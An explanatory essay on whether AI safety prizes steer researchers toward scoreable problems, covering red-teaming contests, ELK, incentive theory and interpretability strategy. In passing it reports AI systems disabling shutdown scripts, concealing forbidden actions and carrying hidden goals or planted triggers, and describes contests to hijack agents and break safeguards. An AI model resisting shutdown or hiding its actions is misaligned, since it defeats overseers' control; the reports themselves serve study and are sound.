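# Whether prizes push AI safety research toward small, measurable results

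## What inducement prizes are and how AI safety prizes are scored

An inducement prize is money promised to whoever first or best achieves a stated result. In a standard example, the Longitude Act of 1714, Britain's Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way of finding a ship's longitude at sea to within half a degree, and left the method to the entrants. Companies, universities and philanthropists now offer such prizes in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some pay for breaking a model's safeguards, others for essays, and one is meant to get rival companies to help inspect each other. In every case the sponsor has to say beforehand what would count as winning. This is easy in some parts of AI safety and close to impossible in others, which is why people disagree about whether prizes push researchers toward small, measurable results.

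### Prizes and grants

A recognition prize, such as a Nobel, rewards work already done, with no target announced beforehand. A grant pays for future work.

| | Inducement prize | Recognition prize | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the risk of failure | The entrants | The researchers, or whoever paid them | The funder |
| Who chooses the problem | The sponsor | The researchers | The applicant, within the funder's programme |
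| When the money arrives | After the result | After the work, sometimes decades later | Before or during the work |

The first row matters most to a researcher deciding what to do next. Someone who spends six months on a losing entry has usually worked unpaid, so it makes sense to ask at the start how likely an entry is to win, and whether anyone will be able to tell a winning entry from a losing one. A grant removes that worry. In *Grant Funding Award*, a template letter from Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which passes on money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, the funder fills in a purpose, and the recipient can accept before producing any result by returning signed terms, a bank form and a tax form.

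A grant-maker also sees the project before it starts. *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) describes how Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC) asked outside organisations, including the Center for AI Safety, for opinions on 30 to 35 proposed grants whose balance of good and harm was debatable. SFC could then decline the ones it thought too risky. A prize sponsor can disqualify a dangerous entry only after someone has done the work. Grants also suit slow projects better. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* calls for sustained support for ambitious research that could shape the field, rather than incremental work. A sponsor can hardly ask for that in a prize with a deadline a few months away.

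### Three ways to pick a winner

A score prize goes to the entry with the best score, as computed by a fixed procedure. The sponsor has to specify the task, the data and the formula completely enough for a program to run the contest. In Stanford AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, for example, open from September to November 2026, entrants submitted code that predicts whether a given AI system answered a given benchmark question correctly. The platform ran the code on recorded answers that the organisers had never released (a hidden test set), so that entrants could not simply memorise the cases, and computed a Brier score for each AI system. The Brier score is the average, over all the questions, of the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A prediction of 90% adds 0.01 to the total being averaged if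 the system was right and 0.81 if it was wrong, so confident errors are penalised heavily. The entry with the lowest score wins.

Teams got a score for each submission, so they could change a detail, submit again and keep the change if the score improved. This is called hill-climbing. The organisers offered a workshop presentation and co-authorship of a paper instead of cash, but a score prize would use the same kind of scoring.

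A threshold prize pays for meeting a single fixed condition, which people must be able to check. In 2026, OpenAI offered $25,000 to anyone who could get past the biological safeguards of its model GPT-5.5. According to TokenFeed's *OpenAI will pay $25,000 to break its own biodefenses* (2026), a single prompt had to succeed on all five test questions. The company might pay smaller sums for partial success at its discretion.

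A winning condition is much harder to write when the sponsor wants safety itself. *Proposal for an AI safety prize*, a post on an online forum, describes a prize for a safe, "aligned" artificial general intelligence, meaning a system of broadly human-level ability that does what people intend. To win, the system would have to appear aligned for at least three months. According to the proposal, this would indicate alignment but not prove it. A system could meet the condition and then behave badly in the fourth month.

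A panel decides who wins a jury prize, so the sponsor can use criteria such as originality or rigour without knowing what the winning entry will look like. In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney doubts that anyone can describe a solution to the alignment problem, or even to a narrow part of it, in enough detail for a technical prize. Delaney therefore considers a jury prize of perhaps billions of dollars, paid once a diverse panel of safety researchers agrees with high certainty that the problem is solved, but decides against it because progress will probably come in many increments that one big prize at the end would not reward. Regular best-paper awards would reward more of them but would take a lot of expert judges' time.

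Sponsors can also combine scoring methods. The White-Box Estimation Challenge of 2026 offered a score prize and a jury-awarded contribution prize for the idea that adds most to understanding.

### A problem with a score and a problem without one

Suppose a sponsor has a list of 1,000 harmful requests that a model ought to refuse, and the model complies with 80 of them. An entrant who retrains it so that it complies with only 20 has cut the failure rate from 8% to 2%. People may argue over whether the list is good or what counts as complying, but the sponsor can settle both before the contest opens. Anyone with the list and the model can then check the result.

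Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, even where people cannot check the answer. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical alignment research, posed the problem and ran a contest for solutions. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a blog post for general readers, retells ELK's main example.

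An AI guards a diamond in a vault, using traps and sensors too complicated for people to follow. After each attempted theft, its trainers look at the camera picture and reward the AI if the diamond appears in it. The AI may learn to protect the diamond, or it may learn to keep the picture looking right. So the trainers add a "reporter", a second output with access to the AI's internal state, and use answers supplied by people to train it to say, for example, whether the diamond is still in the vault. Two very different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" reports what the AI knows, while a "human simulator" reports what a person looking at the camera picture would believe. They give the same answer whenever people label a case correctly. They differ only when people are misled by the picture, and in those cases nobody can supply the correct answer needed to tell them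 apart.

A leaderboard would therefore rank the two reporters equally, unless the people who wrote the answer key had made even one mistake. The human simulator would then copy the mistake and rank higher.

Testers could stage some thefts, so that they know the diamond is gone even though the picture shows it in place, but a perfect score on these would not show whether the reporter answers truthfully about other thefts. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Alignment Research Center objects that a reporter that models people well can also predict which tricks a person would think of staging. It could answer truthfully about all of those and still be wrong about a trick that no person would have invented.

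Progress on ELK has mostly consisted of arguments and counterexamples. One proposal penalises complicated reporters, because looking up a fact in the AI's memory should be simpler than simulating a human mind. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is an AI that represents the vault atom by atom. Finding "the diamond" in such a memory might be more complicated than simulating the person, and the penalty would then favour the wrong reporter. Researchers can learn about the problem from such an exchange, but it is hard to see what score it should get. This is conceptual safety research, which defines a safety problem or argues about possible solutions where no agreed test exists.

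A sponsor who still wants a score for ELK has to settle for a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the sponsor wants. The staged thefts would provide one. Two old ideas describe how relying on a proxy might go wrong.

The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where it is easy to look instead of where the answer is likely to be. The name comes from a joke about a man who looks for his keys under a street lamp, although he dropped them somewhere else, because the light is better there. The worry is that prizes affect researchers' choice of problem in the same way. A researcher able to work on either failure rates or ELK might drift toward failure rates because that work has a clear score and a payment date, even while believing that ELK matters more.

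Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once people earn rewards for raising it. The vault is an example, since the trainers wanted a safe diamond but rewarded a picture of one. In a contest, Goodhart's law takes effect after people have chosen what to work on. An entrant might lower the failure rate by training the model on requests closely resembling the 1,000 on the list, while leaving it as unsafe as before on other kinds of requests.

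### What is on offer in late 2026

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests models for AI developers before release, relaunched its Arena on 20 October 2026. The Arena is an online platform where people compete for money by getting AI models to violate their safeguards, which is called red teaming. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the opening contest offered $300,000, the company's largest sum so far, and that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it. The contest tested whether outsiders could hijack AI agents, which are systems that browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. New scenarios came out each week until 2 November.

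A contest that defines success this simply can attract people whom a research grant would never reach. The top performer on the original Arena, which opened in 2024, was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do this work, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did.

The Arena pays for evidence that a particular model fails in a particular situation, which its developer can then try to fix. The public contests use models with their safeguards in place, so they test the product more than the underlying model. Paying for successful attacks doesn't reward someone who works out why agents are open to hijacking. Failed attacks also reveal little, because the model may be robust or the contest may have ended before anyone found an attack that worked.

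Cambridge Digital Minds opened its *Inter-AI Morality Prize* in late November 2026, calling for entries on how AI systems treat one another and how they should. The three best entries will receive $20,000, $10,000 and $2,500. A panel judges entries on originality, usefulness, rigour, clarity and relevance, without seeing the authors' names. The subject lies partly outside AI safety, because every entry must connect to the moral status or welfare of AI systems, while a link to safety is encouraged but optional. Entries must not have appeared in print or online before the call opened, which makes this an inducement prize rather than a recognition prize.

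The panel can reward a legal analysis, a set of norms or a new way of framing the question without anyone having to devise a test first. It will also accept a benchmark. But the main text is limited to 5,000 words, the deadline is 1 May 2027, and entrants cannot calculate in advance how their work will fare. Cambridge Digital Minds partly offsets the short format with follow-on funding. Any entrant, winner or not, may attach a plan of up to 300 words for further work, and the organisers expect to award $10,000 to $300,000 per project. The largest award would be fifteen times the first prize, so some entrants may value the contest mainly as a route to a grant.

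The largest prize is for inspecting leading AI laboratories before they deploy new systems, which is hardly research. *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, gives the amount as $5 million to $20 million and names the funder only as SFC, which is probably Survival and Flourishing Corp, given the initials and Tallinn's involvement. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million, plus one dollar for every two from other funders, up to another $5 million, which would explain the $20 million maximum. By comparison, the AI Safety Fund, a grant programme that several AI developers and philanthropies set up in late 2023, has had a little over $10 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

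Each inspection involves three parties. An independent, non-governmental body with expertise in auditing AI starts the inspection and is mainly responsible for it. A rival laboratory works for that body as a contractor and lends staff, computing power and AI systems. The inspected laboratory agrees to let them in. The inspectors look for dangers that arise before release, such as an AI system getting data out of the closed environment meant to contain it.

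A prize like this can reward cooperation that laboratories have little commercial reason to start, but a lone researcher with a good idea about ELK would have nothing to submit. It is easy to confirm that an inspection took place with all three roles filled. Judges would have to decide how thorough it was, and 杨 mentions no rule for choosing winners.

People who have looked at prizes like these disagree about how they affect the field. Critics think prizes draw talent to problems that can be scored and away from the conceptual and long-term work that safety may depend on. Defenders think the field has lacked measurable targets and can't tell whether it is making real progress without them. Others agree that the bias exists but attribute it to how sponsors write the rules, and think a better-designed prize could pay for partial results and ideas.

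## The case that scoreable prizes draw work away from the hardest safety problems

Critics of scoreable prizes can point to four reasons why researchers drift toward easier problems. Entrants prefer contests they have a fair chance of winning. Researchers with several duties neglect the ones that nobody measures. Sponsors can offer money only for results they know how to describe. Over the years, funders tend to keep supporting people who have results to show. Each of these could operate without the others, so a good objection to one doesn't refute the rest.

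### What an entrant can expect to win

Suppose two sponsors each offer $50,000. One wants the lowest failure rate on a list of harmful requests, and a capable entrant has a 10% chance of winning. The other wants a solution to ELK. The same entrant has a 1% chance of finding one, and then a 50% chance that the judges recognise it. The average winnings are:

- Failure rates: 10% × $50,000 = $5,000
- ELK: 1% × 50% × $50,000 = $250

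The ELK sponsor would have to offer $1 million to make the two contests equally attractive, since 0.5% of $1 million is $5,000.

Most of this gap comes from the difficulty of ELK, and only a little from the judging. Even if the judges never missed a correct solution, the ELK contest would be worth only $500 to the entrant. An equally difficult problem with perfect scoring would deter people almost as much. But a score can make a problem easier, because entrants can use it to improve their work step by step, while someone working on ELK may spend months on a proposal before anyone finds a counterexample.

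The calculation is based on both entries taking the same number of hours. At 100 hours each, the failure-rate contest pays an average of $50 an hour and the ELK contest $2.50. But someone already paid to think about ELK might need only five hours to write up existing work, and would then also average $50 an hour. A prize for conceptual work may therefore attract people already doing it and very few new ones.

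It also assumes that entrants care only about their average winnings. Most people would rather have a moderate chance of a moderate sum than a tiny chance of a fortune. If the benefit of money to an entrant grows with the square root of the amount, a chance 20 times smaller calls for a prize 400 times larger, so the ELK sponsor would need to offer $20 million instead of $1 million. Experiments on incentives and risk-taking could measure how far researchers avoid such gambles.

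Crowding limits this drift, because each new entrant lowers the others' chances of winning. Ten equally good entrants have a 10% chance each. If another 190 join them, each has a 0.5% chance and average winnings of $250, the same as for ELK, so nobody gains by switching to failure rates. In this example, though, the drift stops only once 200 people are working on failure rates.

The calculation includes only money. A researcher who would give up more than $4,750 to work on ELK will keep doing so. The prize changes the choices of people who are nearly indifferent, such as a student choosing a first project. Other motives can also make a contest more attractive. Delaney points out that a prize that greatly boosts a winner's reputation can draw far more effort than the money alone would, and a high place on a leaderboard is easy to explain to an employer.

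### Paying for one of two tasks

Average winnings help to explain which contest an outsider enters. For someone who already does both kinds of work, the standard analysis is *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers paid by scores to drop creative thinking and written expression in favour of the narrow skills on the test.

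The same model can describe a researcher who spends *m* hours a week on measured work, such as lowering a failure rate, and *u* hours on unmeasured work, such as ELK. The personal cost of working, C(*m* + *u*), depends only on the total. The researcher enjoys work up to a point, say 40 hours, and finds each hour beyond that increasingly unpleasant. An employer offers:

pay = fixed salary + α × measured result

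The measured result is *m* plus some random error, and α is the bonus for each unit of it.

If the researcher moves one hour from ELK to failure rates, the total hours and effort stay the same, but expected pay rises by α. The researcher keeps gaining by moving hours until *u* is zero. Even a tiny bonus has this effect. A larger bonus lengthens the working week, and all the extra hours go to failure rates. If α is zero, the researcher has no reason to favour either task and is willing to divide the 40 hours however the employer asks.

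A researcher who does some of both must earn the same return on the last hour of each task, equal to C′(*m* + *u*), the cost of one more hour of either. Results on ELK can't be measured, so nobody can pay for them and the return on ELK is zero. The bonus for failure rates must therefore also be zero if the researcher is to do both.

Whether that is the best policy depends on how much the employer needs the unmeasured work. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a case where measured work is worthless without it. Any bonus then leaves the employer with nothing of value, while a fixed wage produces 40 hours of a useful mix of both kinds. They prove that the best contract in this case has no bonus, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. The assumption that measured work is worthless on its own is strong. Someone who thinks lower failure rates would make AI safer even if ELK remained unsolved has no reason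 to accept it.

Hours on different tasks are rarely perfect substitutes, either. A theorist may find an hour of leaderboard work more tedious than an hour of theory. In the general version of the model, a bonus shifts effort gradually, and the best bonus depends on the net value of an extra hour of measured work:

value of the measured hour − (value of an unmeasured hour × unmeasured hours lost)

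The employer should pay a smaller bonus if the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes risk. Suppose an extra hour on failure rates is worth $100 but takes half an hour away from ELK research. If an hour of ELK research is also worth $100, the net value is $50, so the bonus should be half what it would be if no ELK research were lost. If an hour of ELK research is worth $300, the net value is −$50 and the employer shouldn't pay a bonus. But the two kinds of work might also help each other, for example if attacking real models gives theorists better ideas. An extra hour on failure rates would then add to ELK research, and the bonus should be more than $100. People can therefore accept this model and still disagree about prizes, because they disagree about whether measured work displaces conceptual work or helps it.

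The economists use the model to explain why home renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, though delays often make homeowners miserable. Homeowners can check the date but find it hard to specify good workmanship. Such bonuses are common in commercial construction, where the work is more standardised and buyers can monitor quality. By the same reasoning, a score prize does less harm where sponsors can also check what the score leaves out.

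Contests differ from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model in two ways. First, an employer loses out when a bonus draws effort away from the unmeasured task, so it has a reason to keep the bonus small. A prize sponsor usually employs none of the entrants, so if a contest tempts a theorist away from ELK for three months, the loss falls on whoever pays the theorist's salary. Second, a bonus adds something for every hour of work, and Holmstrom and Milgrom consider their model best suited to commissions and piece rates over a short period. Most contest entrants get nothing, so a researcher who expects to lose has no financial reason to move even one hour of work to the contest.

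They also suggest, as a remedy, giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another on a flatter wage. A field could do something similar by offering score prizes to outsiders and grants to theorists. The lawyer who topped Gray Swan's original Arena presumably would not have worked on ELK instead, so that contest is unlikely to have taken any of the lawyer's time away from conceptual research. How much work prizes draw away depends on how many people could do either kind, and young machine-learning researchers are the obvious candidates.

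### What a sponsor knows how to ask for

A sponsor who thinks ELK is the most important problem in alignment may still pay for something else. In early autumn 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, looked into a prize of tens of millions of dollars or more for solving open problems in alignment. The money seemed to be available, since Holden Karnofsky, who spoke for a group of large funders, had tentatively expressed interest in spending about $1 billion. The main obstacle was finding a question, because alignment researchers had no consensus on which questions mattered most, and many of the candidates were unlike the engineering problems that had worked well for prizes in the past.

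One person with no earlier experience with prizes did the investigation in about 16 hours, so its conclusions are better read as preliminary. Its reasoning is easy to check, though. Successful inducement prizes have often involved an engineering problem with a clear "victory state", as in the search for longitude. Outsiders can't plan for a prize that depends on the approval of five alignment researchers. The author therefore advised sponsors to choose problems close to engineering, where people can see whether a solution worked, and to avoid an enormous prize for theory.

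The investigation also recommends asking only questions that nearly all alignment researchers accept as good ones, which would rule out much conceptual research. The Center for AI Safety had found that researchers were more willing to enter its contests when the topic belonged to mainstream research. Rethink Priorities took this as a reason to launch a massive prize on a topic only after a well-cited paper has formalised it. A sponsor who followed that advice would pay nothing for the formalising, which may be the hardest part.

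Some of the problems funders considered show what kind of work remains when a prize must be scoreable. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, suggested prizes for working out everything that goes on inside a neural network the size of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014, and for making image classifiers almost immune to deliberately misleading pictures without lowering their average performance. Both are ambitious, and a sponsor could quickly write a test for the second.

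The investigation also shows why it matters where the entrants come from. The author estimated that people had spent 3.1 million hours on AI safety so far, and that a reasonably successful prize might attract another 175,000, an increase of roughly 5%. Both figures are guesses, and the second assumes that the contest would be a fortieth as attractive as the Millennium Prizes, seven awards of $1 million each for famous problems in mathematics. Marie Buhl, a colleague of the author, objected that a large proportion of entrants would have to be new to alignment, or the prize would only redirect existing work. The author listed as a risk that a prize focused more on engineering would take hours away from theoretical research.

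The Millennium Prizes also show that a prize can suit an abstract problem that takes a very long time to solve. Each problem is stated exactly, and mathematicians can check a proof. If a theorist turned part of ELK into a precise conjecture, a sponsor could immediately offer money for a proof. The limit on sponsors applies to problems that nobody has yet made precise, which include most problems in conceptual safety research but not all problems in theory.

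Delaney went through the main areas of AI safety in 2026 and asked which of them suit prizes.

| Area | Fit | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Compute verification, or checking how others use AI chips | Best | A sponsor can specify a working device in detail, such as one that lets a data centre run finished AI models but not train new ones |
| AI control, or preventing harm from a model that may be working against its users | In between | A weak supervisor model could have to catch a stronger model's malicious actions with a set reliability and computing budget |
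| Interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model | Good for some problems | Progress can be easy to verify, but the field may soon abandon the method that a prize names |
| Alignment | Poor for a technical prize | A solution is too hard to describe in advance |
| AI policy | Probably poor | Judging a policy project is subjective |

The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered a $50,000 interpretability prize for finding the hidden trigger in a model they had tampered with. The sponsors knew the answer because they had planted the trigger. If a model developed a hidden aim by itself, nobody would know the answer in advance.

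On this account, prizes work best where people already agree about what they want built. Delaney warns that a large prize may lead people to work on its topic instead of something more important, but does not conclude that sponsors should give up on prizes. Even a prize with a perfect winning condition can have this effect. Prizes also discourage people from sharing early results and failed attempts. This would especially hurt ELK research, which depends on open exchange of proposals and counterexamples.

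### Who stays in the field

A field can also drift toward easy problems without anyone choosing a problem for the money. The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* that this has already happened, and that most safety researchers work on problems where progress is easy instead of the ones that most need solving. The essay is about grants, careers and recruitment in general and doesn't discuss prizes.

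Wentworth imagines two new computer science graduates, Alice and Bob, who each join a training programme or get a short grant. Alice spends a few months on ELK, learns why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems by having them argue against each other. He produces some small but tangible results, so he keeps going, and funders keep paying him. Funders can easily see that he has made progress on something, but nobody has measured whether his results make AI safer, because that is very difficult.

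This effect could be strong. Suppose 100 people start on problems that yield tangible results and 100 on problems that don't, and that 80% of the first group and 20% of the second stay each year. After three years, about 51 people remain in the first group and one in the second. This could happen even if everyone in the second group still believed that ELK matters more.

Wentworth doesn't think selection explains everything, and adds the case of Carol. She begins reading about ELK and notices how bad the problem of tampered sensors is. She wonders whether anyone could solve it without relying on accurate sensors, which Wentworth regards as the real problem. She sees nowhere to start, and within seconds she returns to thinking about something easier. Afterwards, she may justify this by saying that the easier version will bring useful progress, or that it will help with near-term AI systems,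 which can then solve the harder version. Most often, she doesn't think about it again, because the people around her treat her work as useful.

Some of this applies to score prizes. A contest would give Bob a rank and a date to put in his next grant application, while Alice would have nothing to enter. It would also offer Carol an easier problem with a respectable sponsor just when she is most inclined to switch topics. Wentworth also describes a chief executive who hears two theories of AI risk and adopts the one that lets the company keep racing. A company that sponsors a contest may likewise prefer problems whose solutions improve its product, such as stopping outsiders from hijacking its agents.

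Other parts of Wentworth's argument don't apply well to prizes. A contest is open to people whom funders have dropped, and a jury that reads entries without names can't favour applicants with a long list of results. Wentworth mostly blames recruitment through effective altruism student groups, which he thinks bring in ordinary science undergraduates who lack the technical background to make progress on the hardest problems. He would recruit people at about the level of a postdoctoral physicist. If he is right, removing every score prize would change little, and a well-publicised contest might even reach the people he wants.

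### Ideas whose value appears late

Selection also acts on ideas. *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks, the standard tests on which AI researchers compare their systems, make it harder for ideas to survive until they find a new use. The paper borrows the biological term exaptation, which describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and later became vital for another. Tiny bones in the human ear, for example, were once part of the jaw. Ideas can change their use in the same way, but only if someone keeps them alive in the meantime. A score prize is in effect a benchmark with money attached, so the argument applies to it directly.

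Long short-term memory, a type of neural network for handling sequences, is one of the paper's examples. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published it in 1997, when the field was turning to support vector machines, a rival method that appeared stronger on the benchmarks of the time. Their article gathered citations slowly for a decade, and the method later powered voice assistants. New methods often score worse at first because their rivals have been tuned for years. A contest with a deadline would add to this disadvantage, since a rough first version of a better idea can easily lose to a polished older one.

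In 1970, nobody could have set a prize for backpropagation, the procedure that trains modern neural networks, because nobody in AI knew that the field needed it. Its mathematical core appeared that year in Seppo Linnainmaa's master's thesis on rounding errors, which did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos applied such techniques to neural networks in a 1974 thesis, while trying to model political forecasting. The method became popular in machine learning only in 1986.

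Lotfi and colleagues think the problem is worse in safety than in the rest of AI. Decades of experience suggest that higher scores went along with real progress on factual questions, such as whether a photograph contains a bird. But judging whether a system is aligned or safe depends on standards that people have to work out and may never agree on. For instance, several reasonable definitions of fairness contradict one another. A contest held too early would speed up work on whichever definition happened to become popular first.

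The argument about contested standards is strongest for questions such as what values a system should have. It is weaker where people agree on what counts as success or failure. They agree, for example, that the ELK reporter should give a truthful answer about whether the diamond is in the vault, even when they can't check it, and that an agent has failed if it follows a hijacker's instructions.

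Every neglected idea in the paper eventually succeeded, so the examples show delay but can't show that benchmarks destroy ideas. Lotfi and colleagues admit that lost ideas are invisible. They compare the situation to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will turn out to be essential. They also cite evidence that the range of topics in AI research has stopped growing, though they admit that computing costs and the structure of the industry contribute to this. In safety, a ten-year delay could be as bad as a loss if dangerous systems arrive first. But that deadline is also a reason to be wary of ideas that may take decades to become useful.

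### Easy problems may be the right ones

Wentworth concedes that selection would favour easy problems even if they were the right ones to work on. He takes it as given that they mostly aren't, and refers readers to other essays for the argument. A later reviewer rated his essay negatively and replied that much of what he calls streetlighting is "correct prioritization by tractability", since researchers should, other things being equal, prefer problems they can make progress on. The reviewer agreed that streetlighting is sometimes a problem, but thought that most of the essay reflected a difference in taste between Wentworth and the average researcher.

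In the earlier example, the entrant had a 10% chance of success on failure rates and a 1% chance on ELK, so the entrant should choose ELK only if solving it would do more than ten times as much good. Equal prizes favour failure rates either way, because the prize money doesn't reflect how much good a solution would do. This does no harm if ELK is less than ten times as valuable, but above that it steers the entrant to the wrong problem. The two sides therefore disagree largely about how much more valuable ELK is, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

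The same reviewer relays a point from another researcher, Leo Gao, that most work in many fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. If conceptual safety research depends on a few such people, it matters little what the average researcher works on. The people most committed to a problem are also the hardest to draw away with $50,000. The main worry would then be that prizes draw away newcomers who might have joined them.

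Another reviewer found the story of Carol insightful but questioned whether researchers should aim directly at the big problem. The reviewer thought that people with good judgement can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, and that the field should seek deep scientific understanding. This view offers little support for prizes, since a sponsor has to name some kind of target.

Prizes may also be too small to change what a field works on. The opening contest on Gray Swan's relaunched Arena, OpenAI's offer for breaking its biological safeguards and the Inter-AI Morality Prize total $357,500, less than 4% of the money the AI Safety Fund alone has had for grants. The prize for inspections between laboratories is far larger, but it doesn't pay for research. A researcher on a steady salary has little reason to change direction for sums like these, though a student without a steady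 salary might do so.

The size of the prize may not matter much. In a reply to Delaney in August 2026, a commenter named Austin argued that people overrate large prizes, and that publicity, ease of entry and fast feedback matter more. Austin thought Astral Codex Ten's book review contest had been very good at finding talented writers, while some very well-paid essay prizes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had been less successful. If so, raising the ELK prize to $1 million would attract fewer people than the sum suggests. A score prize with a small purse could still attract many, because entrants get feedback after every submission.

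## The case that measurable targets are what safety research needs

Some researchers also want more measurable targets in AI safety for the feedback they provide, with or without prizes. They think that without them, a field can spend years on an idea before anyone notices that it doesn't work. A good target would let researchers drop bad ideas early and build on each other's small improvements. It would also let someone with no credentials prove a point by getting a better result. If they are right, a prize that draws people toward problems that can be scored may help the field.

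### Finding out that an idea is wrong

Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to this view after a disappointing attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) explains why the team gave up that attempt. The team now starts from a "North Star", a goal that would directly help advanced AI go well, and then chooses a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress toward the goal.

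The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal activity down into a large set of candidate concepts, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers hoped these concepts would be easier to read than the raw numbers. They compared designs by how accurately each could rebuild the original activity from a given number of concepts. The scores improved, but the team couldn't say what a smaller error meant, or how small it had to be for the method to be useful.

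The team learned far more when they tried to use the method for something. They had predicted that a classifier built on these concepts would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Researchers who tried to make models forget information got similarly poor results. The method did help people discover unexpected things inside a model, such as a hidden goal, but the team decided that it didn't justify the field's investment and gave it a lower priority.

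The rebuilding error was already an exact number, and a sponsor could easily have based a score prize on it. Entrants would have lowered the error without finding out whether the method was any good, so a measurable target isn't enough. Nanda and colleagues ask whether success on a proxy task would convince them that they had come closer to the North Star, and choose another task if it wouldn't.

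A useful test can be very simple. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was meant to shut it down, which looked like an AI protecting itself. Researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was failing to reconcile its instructions to finish a set of maths problems and to allow the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model complied every time. This explanation may not apply to every model, since the research group Palisade found that some Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt.

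### Small gains and breakthroughs

Suppose ten teams each find a change that cuts a model's rate of harmful answers by a fifth. If each change still has that effect when combined with the others, together they lower a rate of 8% to about 0.9%, even though no single change is dramatic. The teams need a common test to tell which changes to keep.

Richard, a commenter on the DeepMind post, thought that this way of thinking had led much of the field to give up on solving alignment. Richard argued that people can hardly ever say in advance what the most important breakthroughs will be good for, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to do this before they had a theory. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from "marginalist" work, and that many people think such work can substantially reduce the risk from AI.

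Which of them is right depends partly on where the danger lies. Suppose there is a 10% chance of disaster from faults that researchers can already measure, and an independent 10% chance from a problem like ELK. The total risk is 19%. Cutting the measurable part to 1% lowers the total to about 11%, a large improvement, but further work on that part cannot bring the total below 10%.

Nanda and colleagues concede that the most important insights may come from undirected research, and they want some of the field to keep doing it. But they think too many interpretability researchers do undirected research because they enjoy it. Wentworth complains that most safety researchers choose problems where progress is easy. Both complaints fit the work on sparse autoencoders, where researchers could keep lowering an error without learning much about safety.

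The DeepMind team tries to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working, to avoid long detours. It allows more time where results take longer, but a theorist working on ELK might have nothing to show after several two-week periods. Stopping early can also be a mistake. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of the field misread its early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet, the network in the FTX Future Fund's proposed prize. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer seemed interpretable. Cammarata blames its architecture and weak tools, and reports that 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons are easy to interpret with ordinary later improvements, at the same network size and with the same training data.

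Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is correct, full reverse-engineering may be more feasible than the DeepMind team thought, and a prize for explaining GoogLeNet would have had entrants studying an unusually confusing network.

### Work that can pay off within 18 months

Anthropic's interpretability team had long tried to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team has similarly shifted its focus toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while still doing some basic science.

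Lindsey's reasons are more about urgency than measurement. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to work out why. Newer models can also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people may catch fewer problems by reading what the models write.

According to Nanda and colleagues, Lindsey is also wary of focusing too much on objective tasks, finding them useful as a final check but not particularly helpful along the way. A sponsor who shares this view might prefer a threshold prize to a leaderboard, because a threshold prize pays for passing a final check without ranking every attempt.

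Anthropic researchers used a check of this kind on a tool they published in May 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents the tool, a pair of language models. One describes another model's internal activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct that activity from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, much as with a sparse autoencoder. But the researchers also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without the misaligned model's training data.

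The last result matters because of a weakness in an earlier exercise, in which one group gave a model a hidden goal and others tried to find it. Nanda and colleagues point out that the investigators had a dataset containing some obviously suspicious training documents, so some of their solutions amounted to an elaborate text search. A sponsor could offer a prize for the harder version, much like Jane Street's prize for finding a planted trigger.

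### SafeBench, a prize for new measures

If a field lacks good measures, a sponsor can pay people to invent some. The Center for AI Safety did this with SafeBench, a contest for new safety benchmarks that opened in March 2024 and took entries until February 2025, according to its *USD250k in prizes*. Schmidt Sciences provided the $250,000 in prize money. The center reasoned that metrics drive machine learning, so the field needed metrics that rise with real progress on safety.

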